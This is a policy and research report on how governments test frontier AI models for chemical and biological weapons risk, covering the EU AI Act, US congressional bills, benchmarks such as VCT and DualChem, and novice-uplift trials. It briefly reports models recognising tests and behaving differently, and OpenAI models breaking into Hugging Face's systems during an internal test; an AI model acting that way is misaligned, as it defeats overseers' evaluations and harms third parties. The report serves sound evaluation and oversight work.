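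The EU's AI Act leaves most testing to developers, who must run adversarial tests and document the results. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, checks that they comply.

The office can begin by requesting documents. It can evaluate the model itself if the documents don't settle whether the developer has complied, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission may appoint outside experts to evaluate the model. It can request access to the model through a software interface or other suitable technical means, including source code. The Act does not expressly mention access to a version without safeguards. The phrase about technical means is probably broad enough to cover that, but a company could contest that reading.

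If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict a model's availability, or have it withdrawn or recalled. For breaches such as refusing access, the Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, hundreds of times the maximum under California's law. The Act set August 2026 as the starting date for these powers, so they are still new.

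A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply with the Act. Its safety chapter requires signatories to assess every model it covers for four risks, including CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, and to send the AI Office a report on the model. Signatories must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe or they have looked for qualified evaluators and found none. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that refuses must still comply with the Act and show by other means that it does.

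European officials therefore have much stronger powers than British or American ones, but they mostly read developers' accounts of tests. The Act doesn't require the office to approve a model before release, and the office can evaluate a model directly only when the documents are insufficient or an investigation requires it. A government may learn more about a particular model from a routine British test than from a legal power that officials rarely use.

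### What the bodies have agreed among themselves

The three governments also belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, which the American institute founded in November 2024. The other members are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. China, which has the strongest AI companies outside the United States, is not a member.

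In December 2025 members met industry representatives and technical organisations in San Diego to discuss automated evaluations, which software can run and score without a person judging each answer. In February 2026 the network published a list of key practices and open questions. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes the consensus as preliminary and close to CAISI's draft guidance on benchmark tests.

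Agreement on method is useful because two institutes can give the same model the same questions and still get different scores if one allows more attempts or provides better software. But the February agreement covers only automated tests, not trials with volunteers or laboratory work. A shared way of running a benchmark also does not settle what score should count as dangerous. The members' aims differ too. NIST says CAISI takes part to advance American interests and "counter authoritarian influence", which would make it harder to bring China in.

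### Who should do the testing

The move towards the White House has revived an argument about whether a civilian agency should lead. Critics quoted by ABC News fear that officials could alter or mute findings in deference to the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan technical experts to do the work. Supporters reply that being close to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money.

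There is a good case for having security agencies do some of the testing, because they have secret knowledge of who is trying to build a weapon. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department, whose laboratories design nuclear weapons, evaluate models. According to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, the bill would also require a detailed recommendation to Congress, within 360 days, on permanent federal oversight. But the bill is mainly about superintelligence, and the department's expertise in nuclear physics would help less with cyberattacks.

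The usual argument for a civilian agency is that it can publish its methods and work openly with universities, companies and foreign governments. CAISI's recent silence weakens that argument by showing that a civilian agency can also withhold its results. A legal duty to publish methods and unclassified results would probably do more for openness than the choice of department. TRAINS already divides the work reasonably, with civilian scientists organising the tests and security agencies contributing knowledge only they have. A fellowship project described in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* proposes adding an independent assessment to the classified one under Executive Order 14409.

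A separate dispute is whether government employees should run the tests at all. *Check Before Launch*, a memo from the centrist think tank Third Way, argues for compulsory vetting, either by CAISI, which could decide which models are safe to release, or by private auditors called independent verification organisations.

The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* favours the private route and compares it to an independent crash test. CAISI would set the acceptable level of risk with the White House science office, security agencies and outside experts. Private verifiers would monitor the AI companies against that standard and report to CAISI at least twice a year. Private firms could expand testing faster than a federal agency that isn't hiring, and they can pay salaries closer to those of the AI companies.

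However, the case for a new industry of verifiers is weaker when there are so few companies to examine. In comments on a proposed framework, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier developers and suggests that government testing "could be faster and more independent". Private verifiers would have to be built from scratch, and a verifier that lost one customer because of a harsh report could lose about a fifth of its market. The government could reduce the pressure to be lenient by assigning verifiers to companies and paying them from a common fund.

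The institute warns that a requirement to test models before release will be less effective if CAISI can't keep pace with releases. If the agency falls behind, either models will wait for months or officials will approve them after a cursory look. Long delays would also give companies a good argument for abolishing the requirement.

People also use "audit" both for measuring what a model can do and for checking whether a company followed its own safety policy, which an auditor can do without measuring the model's capabilities. Since most companies' policies define their thresholds vaguely, a company could pass the second kind of audit with a dangerous model. The ambiguity in "audit" affects the voluntary accord that the White House reached in September 2026 with SpaceX (which owns xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to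 ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), all six have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. They must also have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by the end of January under the accord, but it sets no date by which the auditors must finish.

The accord also shows that voluntary coverage can be uneven. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISSI but is not among the accord's six companies. Meta and Nvidia joined the accord but were not among the five developers with testing agreements in May. A coalition including Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Future of Life Institute objects to relying on such promises at all. In a letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the coalition asked for mandatory, independent audits, arguing that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow".

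When testing is voluntary, a company can decline, and a careless company has the most to hide. Still, voluntary agreements have given governments their deepest access so far, including to models without safeguards, and they did so before any American law required it. Engineers who want a test to succeed will explain how the model works and help fix the testers' software, whereas a company acting under compulsion may hand over only what the law specifies. A law requiring access would therefore need to spell out what companies must provide, including a version without safeguards, enough computing power to draw out the model's full ability, and enough time before release to act on the result.

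### The proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three substantial proposals for mandatory oversight of frontier AI, none of which had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
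|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a dangerous model | Government approval | Government safety standards, with power for the Commerce Secretary to block release |

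The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the original in July with four co-sponsors, seven weeks after publishing a much longer draft, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026). That version would have required large developers to publish a safety framework with thresholds for catastrophic risk, undergo a yearly audit of their compliance with it, and publish a redacted version of the audit report, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

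The July bill would also have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. The longer draft would have overridden state laws more broadly. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework yet proposed but judged that it would do more harm than good as written, because it displaced so many state laws. None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws, though Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revised FRONTIER Act.

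Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. It would amount to a licensing system, since developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If so, the administration's voluntary tests have more force in practice than their legal status suggests, and companies would at least know what they have to show if the system became law. When the evidence is unclear, licensing lets officials withhold approval until the developer provides better evidence, whereas under a power to block they have to justify stopping the model.

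The SAFE AI Act would give the government the most direct access to models. Its evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use and again before release. Testing only before release would be too late to prevent incidents like the one in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test.

CAISSI doesn't have enough staff to put evaluators inside companies. If each evaluator cost $300,000 a year in salary and overheads, placing four at each of five companies would take $6 million of the center's current $10 million budget, before any spending on computing power or laboratory work. Evaluators who spend every day with a company's engineers may also come to share their outlook, as can happen to inspectors in other industries. Rotating evaluators between companies would reduce this risk.

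The same proposal would let CAISI require companies to set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them, and to keep to those limits. Limits on inputs such as computing power would be fairly easy to check, but limits on capability growth would be much harder because nobody has a unit for measuring how much closer a model brings someone to a weapon.

Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models took against third parties. This would seem to cover a model that broke into another company's network on its own. It would less clearly cover a person who deliberately used a model's advice to make a weapon, because the harmful act would then be the user's.

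*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) adds that violations would bring civil penalties. Maloy is a Republican, which makes the SAFE AI Act the only one of the three with formal support from both parties. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately receive emergency powers to halt a model, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the law in January 2027, regular testing might not begin until July 2028. Until then, the Secretary would have to decide on emergency orders using whatever evidence the companies had agreed to share.

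## Automated tests of chemical and biological knowledge

The cheapest way for a government body to examine a model is to give it a written exam that software can mark. Much of the published evidence on chemical and biological capability comes from such benchmarks. Most of their questions concern *dual-use* knowledge, which is useful for both legitimate research and weapons work. Test makers have good reason to avoid openly dangerous questions, because a collection of them with correct answers would help an attacker.

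### How a benchmark is built and scored

Specialists write the questions, and other specialists check them. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) describes this process for a large biology benchmark. Most of the writers had, or were studying for, a PhD in biology or a related field. Reviewers checked that each answer was correct, that the question gave enough information to find it, and that no other source contradicted it. For troubleshooting questions, the writers took a laboratory protocol, introduced an error that would clearly spoil the result, and asked which error explained the failure.

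The scoring rule affects the result as much as the questions do. If each question has one right answer among four, a model that guesses will score about 25%. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that makes several of the main biology tests, uses a stricter rule for most of them. Each question comes with between four and ten statements, and the model must select all the correct ones and none of the others. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which compares 13 open-weight models, gives the formula:

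Accuracy = (1/N) × Σ 1[Ŝᵢ = Sᵢ]

Here N is the number of questions, Sᵢ is the set of correct statements in question i, and Ŝᵢ is the set the model selected. The bracketed term is 1 if the two sets match exactly and 0 otherwise, so a model that finds only three of four correct statements gets no credit. Guessing hardly helps, because seven statements can be marked true or false in 128 ways.

This rule can make small differences in knowledge look large. Suppose every question has seven statements, and a person judges each one correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. That person will get about 21% of the questions right (0.8⁷), while someone who judges 92% of the statements correctly will get about 56%. These two scores are close to the actual scores of human experts and the best model on SecureBio's virology test. The model's score is more than two and a half times the experts'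 score, but the model may be only moderately better at judging individual statements.

Some tests instead require written answers, which a person or a model must mark. For one SecureBio test, Reflection AI had three other models compare each answer with a marking guide written by experts, and it accepted the majority verdict. This saves experts a lot of time, but all three models could make the same mistake.

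On at least two of its tests, SecureBio gave biologists questions matched to their own specialities, while the models had to answer all of them. This should have favoured the biologists, but the models still did better. The tests don't score other parts of a biologist's job, such as handling equipment, noticing that something looks wrong and deciding what to try next. The lower company thresholds concern people with basic training, so governments can use an expert's score mostly as a measure of how hard the questions are.

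### The main tests

An early standard test was the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), published in 2024. It has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 408 on chemistry, according to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). The highest scores the report lists for open-weight models are 86.4% in biology and 76.5% in chemistry. *SciHazard* (2026), a paper proposing a different benchmark, criticises WMDP and similar tests for measuring factual recall instead of realistic misuse. Newer tests put more weight on practical problems.

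SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is the best known of these tests. It covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The current version has 279 questions, of which 172 require the model to interpret an image. Reflection AI used the other 107. SecureBio also has three non-public tests: the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT), the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) and World-Class Biology (WCB).

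| Test | Questions used | Human score | Best model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, practical virology | 107 | 21.1% (experts) | 56.4% |
| HPCT, laboratory work with human pathogens | 100 | Median below 31% (expert biologists) | 61% |
| MBCT, routine molecular biology | 200 | Median below 33% (expert biologists) | 59.3% |
| WCB, advanced research problems | 96 | Mean below 14% (PhD-level biologists) | 47.9% |
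| DualChem, dual-use chemistry | 600 | About 32% (people with chemistry degrees) | About 67% |

The first four model scores come from Reflection AI's comparison. Since it covered only open-weight models, the best closed models probably score higher.

Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, say that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited SecureBio's benchmarks in documents for major releases. SecureBio also licenses tests to several AI companies, has a contract with CAISSI and takes part in one with the EU's AI Office. Companies and governments therefore depend heavily on one organisation's judgement about which biological knowledge matters. If that judgement were wrong, their results could all be misleading even if they agreed.

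DualChem is the first benchmark from a research agreement that the company Scale AI signed with CAISSI in February 2025. Scale published the results 20 months later. Chemistry experts wrote the 600 questions, government specialists advised on the scope, and PhD-level reviewers checked the questions. They cover molecular design, synthesis, purification and other laboratory work, and each could come from an honest researcher or someone with harmful aims. Scale tested more than 30 models. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that the models answered about half the questions correctly on average, and the best answered about 67% correctly.

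Scale also measured how much a model helped people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry. Their scores rose from about 32% to about 48%, an uplift ratio of 1.5. These participants are a sensible choice, because Anthropic's threshold for known weapons refers to people with an undergraduate science degree or similar training. But models alone averaged 50%, so depending on which model the participants used, they may have done little more than pass on its answers. The test also used written questions, so it doesn't show that anyone became better at practical chemistry.

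DualChem also tests safeguards. Models often identified a question as potentially dual-use and then answered it anyway. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, told FedScoop (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026) that this was the most surprising result. The researchers expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. The models' ratings of the severity of each risk also agreed only weakly with the experts' ratings. A government should keep these findings separate from the accuracy scores, since a developer could train a model to refuse more questions without removing any of its chemistry knowledge.

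LABBench2 is broader and less related to weapons. Its roughly 1,900 tasks include finding information in papers and databases, troubleshooting protocols, working with DNA sequences and planning experiments. It replaced LAB-Bench, on which models had come close to full marks in several categories. Laurent and colleagues tested the same kinds of ability in more realistic settings and removed most of the multiple-choice options. Accuracy was 26 to 46 percentage points lower than on LAB-Bench, depending on the model and type of task. The models tested, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, are no longer the strongest available, so part of that gap has probably closed.

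### What NIST asks of evaluators

In January 2026 CAISI published NIST AI 800-2, a voluntary draft guide to automated benchmark tests, aimed mainly at technical staff who test AI systems. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guide has three parts: defining the objective and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST says benchmarks cannot meet every objective but may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources.

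The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), published in July, builds on the NIST draft and is aimed more specifically at outside evaluators. It recommends that evaluators write down exactly which ability they want to measure before testing, and explain why their chosen questions measure it. Any comparison with humans should be statistically sound. If software marks the answers, evaluators should check a sample of its marks against human judgements. The marking should be the same for every model, but the prompts can differ if the aim is to find the best each model can do.

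The first of these steps is the hardest in tests for weapons risk. An evaluator can define "knowledge of laboratory virology" fairly precisely and write questions about it. But the company thresholds refer to something like "significant help to a novice", which a written exam doesn't measure. The network warns that automation can make this worse by leading evaluators to test abilities that a machine can mark easily.

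Neither the guide nor the network's February list of practices specifies what score should count as dangerous. The guide also leaves out trials with people. In November, CAISSI issued a separate draft on those trials, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

Princeton University's response to the January draft, *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), argues that accuracy alone is not enough and that reliability matters too. This seems especially relevant to novices. If a model answers 60% of questions correctly, a user without training may have no way of knowing which answers are wrong, while an expert could spot many of the mistakes and use the remaining answers.

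### Why a score can mislead

**Scores near the ceiling.** A benchmark can no longer rank the leading models once they all score near the top. On the biology part of WMDP, two models scored 86.4% and 86.3%, each with a margin of error of nearly two points. Some tests reach this stage almost as soon as they are published. OpenAI published MedChemBench, a 99-question test of chemistry for drug discovery, in November 2026. OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, earned 84.5% of the available points, and two slightly older models earned 83.3% and 82.0%, according to IT之家's *OpenAI推出MedChemBench基准，评估AI辅助药物研发能力* (2026), a Chinese news report.

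The usual remedy is a harder test, but its scores can't be compared directly with the old ones. Laurent and colleagues therefore compared results on both versions of their benchmark. Without such a comparison, a government could mistake a difference in scores caused by the new test for a change in capability.

Scores can also cluster well below the maximum. The top five models on HPCT all scored between 60% and 61%. The weakest of the 13 models scored 48.3%, well above the expert reference of 31%, so outscoring experts no longer distinguishes one model from another on this test.

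Small tests also make scores harder to interpret. NIST has published a statistical guide, AI 800-3, which distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its likely accuracy on similar questions. The best VCT score, 56.4%, is based on only 107 questions, so as an estimate of accuracy on similar questions it has a margin of error of roughly nine points either way. Reflection AI ran each test three times, which reduces the effect of chance in a model's answers but not in the choice of questions. The gap between models and experts is too large to be due to chance, but a four-point gap between two models could easily be.

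**Leaked questions.** A model may have seen the questions, or the papers behind them, during training. OpenAI says it cannot rule this out for MedChemBench, which draws on published papers and patents. Anyone can download the LABBench2 tasks, so future models may train on them, deliberately or by accident. Scale has kept DualChem's questions private for this reason. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning that their scores improve more than the underlying ability does.

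Keeping the questions private also prevents outside scientists from checking them for mistakes or judging whether they are relevant. A reasonable compromise would be to let independent experts inspect the questions under a confidentiality agreement and publish their assessment. In July, NIST began a programme that tests models on data they have not seen (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*). Its first subjects are quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*), so it won't immediately help to test knowledge of weapons.

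**Weak elicitation.** Trivial problems with a test's setup can lower a model's score. Reflection AI's testing software gave models an answer format that included a dollar sign as a placeholder. Some models copied the dollar sign, and the software treated their answers as missing until the testers corrected for it. On LABBench2, the interface for one OpenAI model did not accept the file types that some tasks used, which artificially lowered the model's score on those tasks.

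Refusals have a similar effect. Three of the SecureBio tests count a refusal as a wrong answer, so a model can score poorly even if it knows the answers. On the fourth, WCB, Reflection AI counted refusals separately. Its own model, Beam, refused 4.9% of the time, and excluding those answers raised its score from 37.9% to 39.8%. The correction was small but could be large for a model with stronger safeguards. It is also imperfect because the refused questions may have been harder, so testing a version without safeguards would be better.

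Tools can make a bigger difference. Web search and the ability to run code substantially improved results on several parts of LABBench2, and largely removed the differences between models on the DNA sequence tasks. A score obtained without tools may therefore be a poor guide to what someone could do with the same model and ordinary software. Scores can also be too high, because evaluators who keep adjusting their prompts to suit a particular set of questions may get a result that the model wouldn't match on new ones. The network asks evaluators to record each adjustment and its effect, so that readers can judge whether this has happened.

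Models can also sometimes recognise a test and behave differently during it.

**Written answers and laboratory skill.** Much of the difficulty in laboratory work lies in carrying out the procedure, noticing that it has failed and working out which observations matter. The writer of a troubleshooting question has already done most of this. The question also has a known answer, whereas a real experiment may fail for several reasons at once. The VCT questions with images are a little closer to real work because the model has to interpret them, but Reflection AI left these questions out.

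Laurent and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark also simplifies research by leaving out physical experiments, unclear goals and projects that last for days or weeks. Mueller and Donoughe, whose organisation makes the tests, call the relationship between benchmark scores and real-world risk an open question. The laboratory trial *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* found no significant benefit from models, although models at the time already did well on biology benchmarks.

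An overall score can also hide large differences between types of task. On MedChemBench, GPT-6.2 Astra earned 95.4% of the points for working out molecular structures but only about half of those for selecting compounds and predicting their numerical properties. If an attacker's main obstacle were selecting compounds or predicting their properties, the overall score of 84.5% would exaggerate the help available. Test makers could avoid this by reporting results for each type of task, and governments could then compare those results with what their own experts believe holds attackers back.

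### What a high or low score justifies

A high score on a test that the model hasn't seen is good evidence that it has specialist knowledge and can apply it to written problems, but doesn't establish that a novice could make a weapon with its help. The score justifies a more expensive test, such as a trial with volunteers, and perhaps temporary safeguards during that test.

A high score also doesn't determine what a company should do. Beam had the highest HPCT score of the 13 models, about twice the expert reference, but Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited" because comparable open-weight models were already available. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline, and against that baseline the same score could support a much more worrying conclusion.

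A low score can show that a model cannprovide a kind of help that an attacker would need, if the testers removed its safeguards, gave it suitable tools and tried several ways of asking. Otherwise, the score may only mean that the test was badly run. Low scores are also becoming rare, since the best open-weight models now beat the human reference on all four SecureBio tests.

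## Controlled trials: do people do better with the model?

To test whether a model crosses a threshold defined by how much it helps novices, researchers can run a randomised trial. They recruit people like those the threshold describes, randomly assign each of them to work with or without the model, set everyone the same task and compare how many succeed. People who choose to use a model may already be more able or more persistent than people who don't, and random assignment tends to even out such differences. Any gap between the groups should therefore come from the model or from luck, and researchers can calculate how big a gap luck alone could produce.

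### One trial in detail

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports the largest published trial of laboratory work, which the research organisation Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Its 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main methods. They worked alone on five tasks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Together the tasks stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the researchers kept them separate and used no dangerous pathogens.

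Of these participants, 76 could use the internet, including search engines, textbooks and YouTube, on laptops that blocked AI tools. The other 77 had the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers turned off. All participants took a four-hour course on using language models before being randomly assigned to a group. For each task, participants received a goal but no instructions, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones.

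The researchers set measurable standards for success, such as the proportion of cells still alive. They also registered their main outcome in advance, so they couldn't choose a more favourable one later. To succeed, a participant had to complete all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from. After the sessions had ended, the researchers lowered the pass mark for one task because they had given participants too little material to reach the original mark reliably. They still didn't know who had used a model, so they could not have moved the mark to favour either group.

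Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The uplift ratio is therefore:

U = (4/77) ÷ (5/76) ≈ 0.79

The model group had a slightly lower success rate than the control group. But there were only nine successes in total, and two more in the model group would have raised the ratio of its success rate to the control group's to 1.18.

A confidence interval shows how much the ratio could be off because of chance. One common approximation uses the logarithm of the ratio, which has a standard error of:

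SE = √(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) ≈ 0.65

Multiplying and dividing 0.79 by e^(1.96 × 0.65) gives a 95% interval of about 0.22 to 2.83. Active Site used a method better suited to small counts and got 0.24 to 2.62. If researchers repeated a trial like this many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true ratio.

This result is compatible with models cutting a novice's chances by three-quarters, making no difference, or more than doubling them, but it is hard to reconcile with a fivefold or tenfold increase. A government worried about a tenfold increase could take some comfort from that, at least for those models and people like those participants, but one that had set its threshold at a doubling would have learned very little. Press summaries of "no significant difference" can easily obscure how wide the range of possible effects is.

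More successes would have made the trial more precise, because the terms in the formula that depend on them, 1/4 and 1/5, account for nearly all of the standard error. Active Site had planned for many more, assuming 18.8% of people would succeed without models and 40.4% with them. Subject experts and forecasters with strong track records also overestimated the success rates, predicting 12% and 27%. At the success rate the internet group achieved, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

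Ruling out a doubling would take a much larger trial. If models made no difference and 6% of people succeeded in each group, researchers would need nearly 700 people per group for a 90% chance that the interval excludes a doubling. That is about nine times as many as Active Site had, and running a laboratory for that many novices would be very expensive.

The trial's other measures were more favourable to the models. Of the people with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without. If models had no effect, a gap at least that large in their favour would arise by chance about 6% of the time. People with models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

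After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which estimates how probable different effects are given the data and some starting assumptions. This analysis estimated the uplift on a typical task at 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62, and an 85.5% probability that models helped at all. It deserves less weight than the registered outcome because the researchers chose it after seeing results. I think the evidence as a whole still leans towards models helping novices get further, even if few of them finish.

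### Trials of written plans and computer work

Early trials studied the planning of attacks because this is cheaper and safer to study than laboratory work. RAND, an American research organisation, published one such trial in 2024. It randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model, according to Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. Access to a model made no significant difference to how viable the plans were (p = 0.64). The models dated from the summer of 2023.

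OpenAI published a trial of GPT-4 the same year, with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Those with the model wrote slightly more accurate and complete answers, but the gains were not statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for measuring many outcomes at once. Without such a correction, a trial that tests 20 outcomes at the usual 5% level will produce one false alarm on average even if the model has no effect. The psychologist Gary Marcus objected that the correction was too strict, and for a safety test he had a point, since a stricter standard makes it easier to miss a real danger. Both trials are now mainly of historical interest because the models they tested were far weaker than today's.

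Two trials published in 2026 used newer models. Gupta and colleagues tested an unreleased Amazon model on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack plans. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (*in silico* means done on a computer), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices written and programming problems in biology.

| Trial | Participants | Models | Time allowed | Main result |
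|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active Site, laboratory work | 153 | Leading models of mid-2025 | Eight weeks | No significant difference in completing the core tasks |
| Zhang and colleagues, computer tasks | 57 | Leading models of mid-2025 | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17% |
| Gupta and colleagues, written attack plans | 527 | An unreleased Amazon model | One or two days | Material uplift only for radiological weapons |

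The Amazon trial recruited people with some relevant education but no completed degree in the subject, though it set no minimum education for the nuclear group. One group planned without the model on the first day and revised with it on the second, another never had the model, and a third had it from the start. Experts who did not know which participants had used the model then scored each plan for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success.

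Gupta and colleagues also defined material uplift in advance. The improvement had to be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale on at least one measure, both for people planning from scratch and for people revising plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then trained the model further and updated its filters, and on a retest the model no longer exceeded the limit. The retest therefore measured the safeguards more than the underlying capability.

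Fixing the rule beforehand was an improvement on earlier studies, but this rule can miss large relative increases in small risks. Its limit is a tenth of the scale, which is ten percentage points on a scale from 0% to 100%. Experts' lowest average estimate of the chance that a model-assisted biological plan would cause mass casualties was 2.6%. If the estimate without the model had been 0.5%, the model would have multiplied the chance by about five, but the increase of 2.1 points would have been far below the limit. For rare but catastrophic outcomes, the ratio may matter more than the difference in percentage points.

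The revision test also lacked a group that revised its plans on the second day without the model, so any improvement could partly reflect an extra day's work.

The trial showed that the quality of a model's instructions is a poor measure of uplift. Experts rated the model's instructions as expert-level or better for 69% of the chemical plans, yet found no material uplift in that domain. Participants without the model may have found adequate instructions elsewhere, or those with it may not have known how to use the instructions it gave them. A red team that had only read the model's answers would probably have reached a more alarming conclusion.

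Zhang and colleagues found much larger effects. They report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio, and odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. At 5% accuracy the odds are 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of about 0.22, or an accuracy of about 18%. Accuracy was therefore roughly three and a half times as high with the model, which is still a large increase. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the figure as "4.16 times more accurate". A government that compared this figure with a threshold stated as a ratio of success rates would overestimate the uplift.

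On SecureBio's virology test, novices with models scored 27.7%, novices without them scored 5.1%, and experts scored 22.2%. On its human pathogen test, the scores were 41.3%, 10.4% and 31.0%, in the same order. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not use AI, so these results do not show that the novices were better virologists than the experts.

Another weakness of the study is that only ten of its 57 participants, none with a scientific background, answered the questions for six of the eight sets of tasks. They alternated between working with and without models in a fixed order, so this part was not randomised. Comparing each person with themselves removes differences in ability, but ten people are too few to represent novices in general, and some had tested language models before.

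Models working alone often beat the novices using them. On the molecular biology test, novices with models scored 25.3%, while models alone scored 49.2%. Many novices would evidently have done better by copying the model's answer. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, where people with models outscored even the best model alone. However, a few participants had found that exam's questions online, so this result may be unreliable.

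Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with access to models gave no indication of difficulty getting past the safeguards.

UK AISI ran a smaller trial, the study of protocol writing that found the 4.7-fold difference in odds described earlier. Anthropic also tested novices with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Claude 4 models and, according to Zhang and colleagues, found notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon. Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier uplift studies for having as few as eight to ten participants. Samples that small give imprecise results. For example, if two of eight people succeed without a model and five of eight succeed with it, the ratio of success rates is 2.5, but the approximation used above gives an interval of roughly 0.7 to 9. A company could reasonably add safeguards because of such a result, but a trial of that size would be much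 weaker support for a claim that a model was safe.

### Why the laboratory results look different

The laboratory trial and the computer trial used models of about the same age, so newer models can't explain the difference. Chance probably doesn't explain all of it either. If accuracy without a model was 5%, the interval that Zhang and colleagues report corresponds to a ratio of success rates between about 2.4 and 5.3. Active Site's interval ends at 2.62, so the two barely overlap. The comparison is rough because the tasks and participants were different, but something about laboratory work does seem to make a model less useful to a novice.

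One reason is that a user can submit a model's finished answer to a computer task, but has to do laboratory work by hand. Participants in both of Active Site's groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. A video can show careful handling, which is hard to convey in text. Participants with models could have uploaded photographs of their work for analysis, but 40% of them never uploaded an image.

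Novices also couldn't tell when the model was wrong. For the DNA assembly task, models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than people without them, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. A wrong answer matters more in a laboratory than on an exam, because it can waste several days and a novice may not know which of many steps went wrong.

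Participants counted as successful only if they completed all three core tasks, so help with one could easily go undetected in the main outcome. Models seem to have helped people grow cells, the easiest of the three tasks. But anyone who then got stuck on the DNA task counted as a failure, however quickly they had grown the cells. The step-by-step measures were therefore more sensitive than the main outcome.

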